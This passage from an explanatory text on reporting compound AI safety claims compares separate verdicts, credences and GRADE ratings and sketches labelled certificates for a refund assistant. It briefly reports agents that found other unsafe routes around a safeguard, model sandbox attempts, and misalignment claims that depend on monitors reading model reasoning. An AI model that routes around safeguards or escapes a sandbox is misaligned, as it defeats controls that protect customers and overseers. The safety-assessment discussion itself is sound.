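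The score of 0.71 can change even if the model doesn't. If the reviewer had assigned "low severity" a value of 0.95, which keeps the grades in the same order, the score would be 0.84. If the reviewer had counted sessions of 20 independent scenarios instead of single scenarios, only 74% of sessions would be free of attempts, and the score would be 0.53. The calculation also doesn't show that anything happens 71% of the time, or that anyone should believe anything to degree 0.71.

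Multiplying two different kinds of number can give a meaningful result. If severity is a cost in pounds, the failure rate times the average cost of a failure is the expected loss per session. If a reviewer has a credence of 0.1 that the refund assistant contains a certain fault, and the fault would spoil 2% of sessions, the reviewer should expect it to spoil the next session with probability 0.002. In both cases the two numbers are about the same event, and a rule of probability gives their product a meaning. The rate of sandbox attempts and the credence about biology are not about the same event, so their product has no such meaning.

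### Three ways to report the whole

A developer who can't multiply the results for the parts of a compound claim still has to tell readers something about the whole claim. The table shows three ways to report the Anthropic example, using the evidence available in November. The credences and certainty ratings are invented.

| Way of reporting | What readers would see | What they would not see |
|---|---|---|
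| Separate verdicts with conditions | Below CB-2: supported by expert judgement. No doubling due to AI: undecided. Low misalignment risk: supported by argument, provided that monitors can read the model's reasoning. All three: undecided | How much weight to give each verdict |
| Credences | 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, so between 0.3 and 0.5 for all three | Which numbers come from tests and which are guesses |
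| Certainty ratings | Low, Low and Very Low, so at most Very Low for all three | Whether the claims are likely to be true |

Separate verdicts keep the most information. A reader can see that the second part keeps the whole claim undecided, and what evidence would settle it. The combined verdict follows from the three-valued table for "and", so nobody has to invent a number. But the table ignores degree. "Undecided" covers both a part that is almost certainly true and one that is almost certainly false, and someone who must decide next week whether to allow a deployment may need to know which.

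Credences help with that decision because they can be weighed against the consequences of each option and revised when new evidence comes in. A reviewer who lowers the middle credence from 0.5 to 0.3 after reading METR's report gets a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the conjunction. However, the reviewer can't assign a credence to the third part until someone defines "low" and settles, for example, whether a 1% chance of catastrophe counts. The reviewer could set a limit and estimate the probability that the risk is below it, or estimate the probability of catastrophe directly. Either way, the reviewer adds information that Anthropic's verdict does not contain, and the final figure makes a guess look as reliable as a measurement.

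The GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which comes from medicine, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at High. Reviewers lower the rating for flawed studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, publication bias, and indirectness, which means that the people or treatments studied differ from those in question. The biology trial would lose at least one level for its wide interval and, as evidence about Opus 5.5, another for testing older models, so it would rate Low or below.

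*Toward Safe LLM Agents* is a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models. Seven of its nine principal claims received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The reviewers put 12 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 6 at low risk. The other 6 made no empirical claim that could be rated.

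The review reports a study of agents much like the refund assistant, which carry out transactions for customers. A safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The second figure is the rate of a conjunction and could not have been predicted from the first. Both figures come from a single study, and the review calls for an independent replication. Without that warning, readers could take the percentages to be better established than they are.

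A rating thus shows how far a number may move, which a credence does not. Ratings have two weaknesses for compound claims. First, a rating describes the evidence and not the claim, so it is useless without a verdict. There can be High certainty that a system is unsafe. Second, ratings are hard to combine. Under GRADE, a set of critical outcomes gets the lowest rating among them, regardless of how many there are, so ten parts with Moderate evidence would get the same overall rating as one.

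It seems best to give each part of a published safety claim its own verdict, with the conditions and a certainty rating beside it. A credence is worth adding when a decision depends on it, and the report should then name who estimated it. A single score for the whole claim is quicker to read but hides which part is in doubt.

### Certificates that mark what has been proved

Separate verdicts can also be written in a form that a computer can check. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in the 1990s. The producer of a program sends it with a formal proof of some property, such as that the program never reads memory it has no right to read. The recipient runs a small, trusted checker on the program and the proof, and so doesn't have to trust the producer. Checking the proof is easy, even though finding it may be hard.

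The same idea can cover a pipeline in which ordinary software surrounds an AI model. Nobody can prove that the model will judge every refund correctly, but engineers can often prove things about the software around it. A certificate therefore has to label each claim with the kind of support it has. For the refund assistant's payments it might contain three entries:

1. Proved: the payment program never sends a refund unless the judge has approved it. The certificate includes the proof.
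2. Tested: the judge approved an unauthorised refund in 1 of 500 sessions, so at the 95% level it does so in at most 0.95% of sessions. The certificate includes the counts, the distribution of the sessions and a digital fingerprint of the exact model.
3. Assumed: future sessions come from the same distribution.

Together these imply that the shop pays unauthorised refunds in at most 0.95% of sessions. The conclusion gets the label "tested, under an assumption" because a claim that depends on several premises can't have better support than the weakest of them. Without the labels, a reader who sees "proof" in the first entry might think the conclusion had been proved.

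The labels also show which evidence is affected when something changes. If the shop replaces the judge with a newer model, the fingerprint no longer matches and the second entry lapses. The proof about the payment program still holds, so the shop only has to repeat the 500 sessions. If traffic shifts towards fraudsters, only the third entry is affected, but the conclusion is no longer supported.

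A checker can confirm that the proof is valid and that 0.95% follows from 1 failure in 500, but not that anyone ran the 500 sessions, that the labels were right, or that the third entry is true. A certificate for the three Anthropic verdicts would have no entries marked "proved", but the company would still have to list, as a separate premise, that Opus 5.5 is no riskier than the models it assessed in August.
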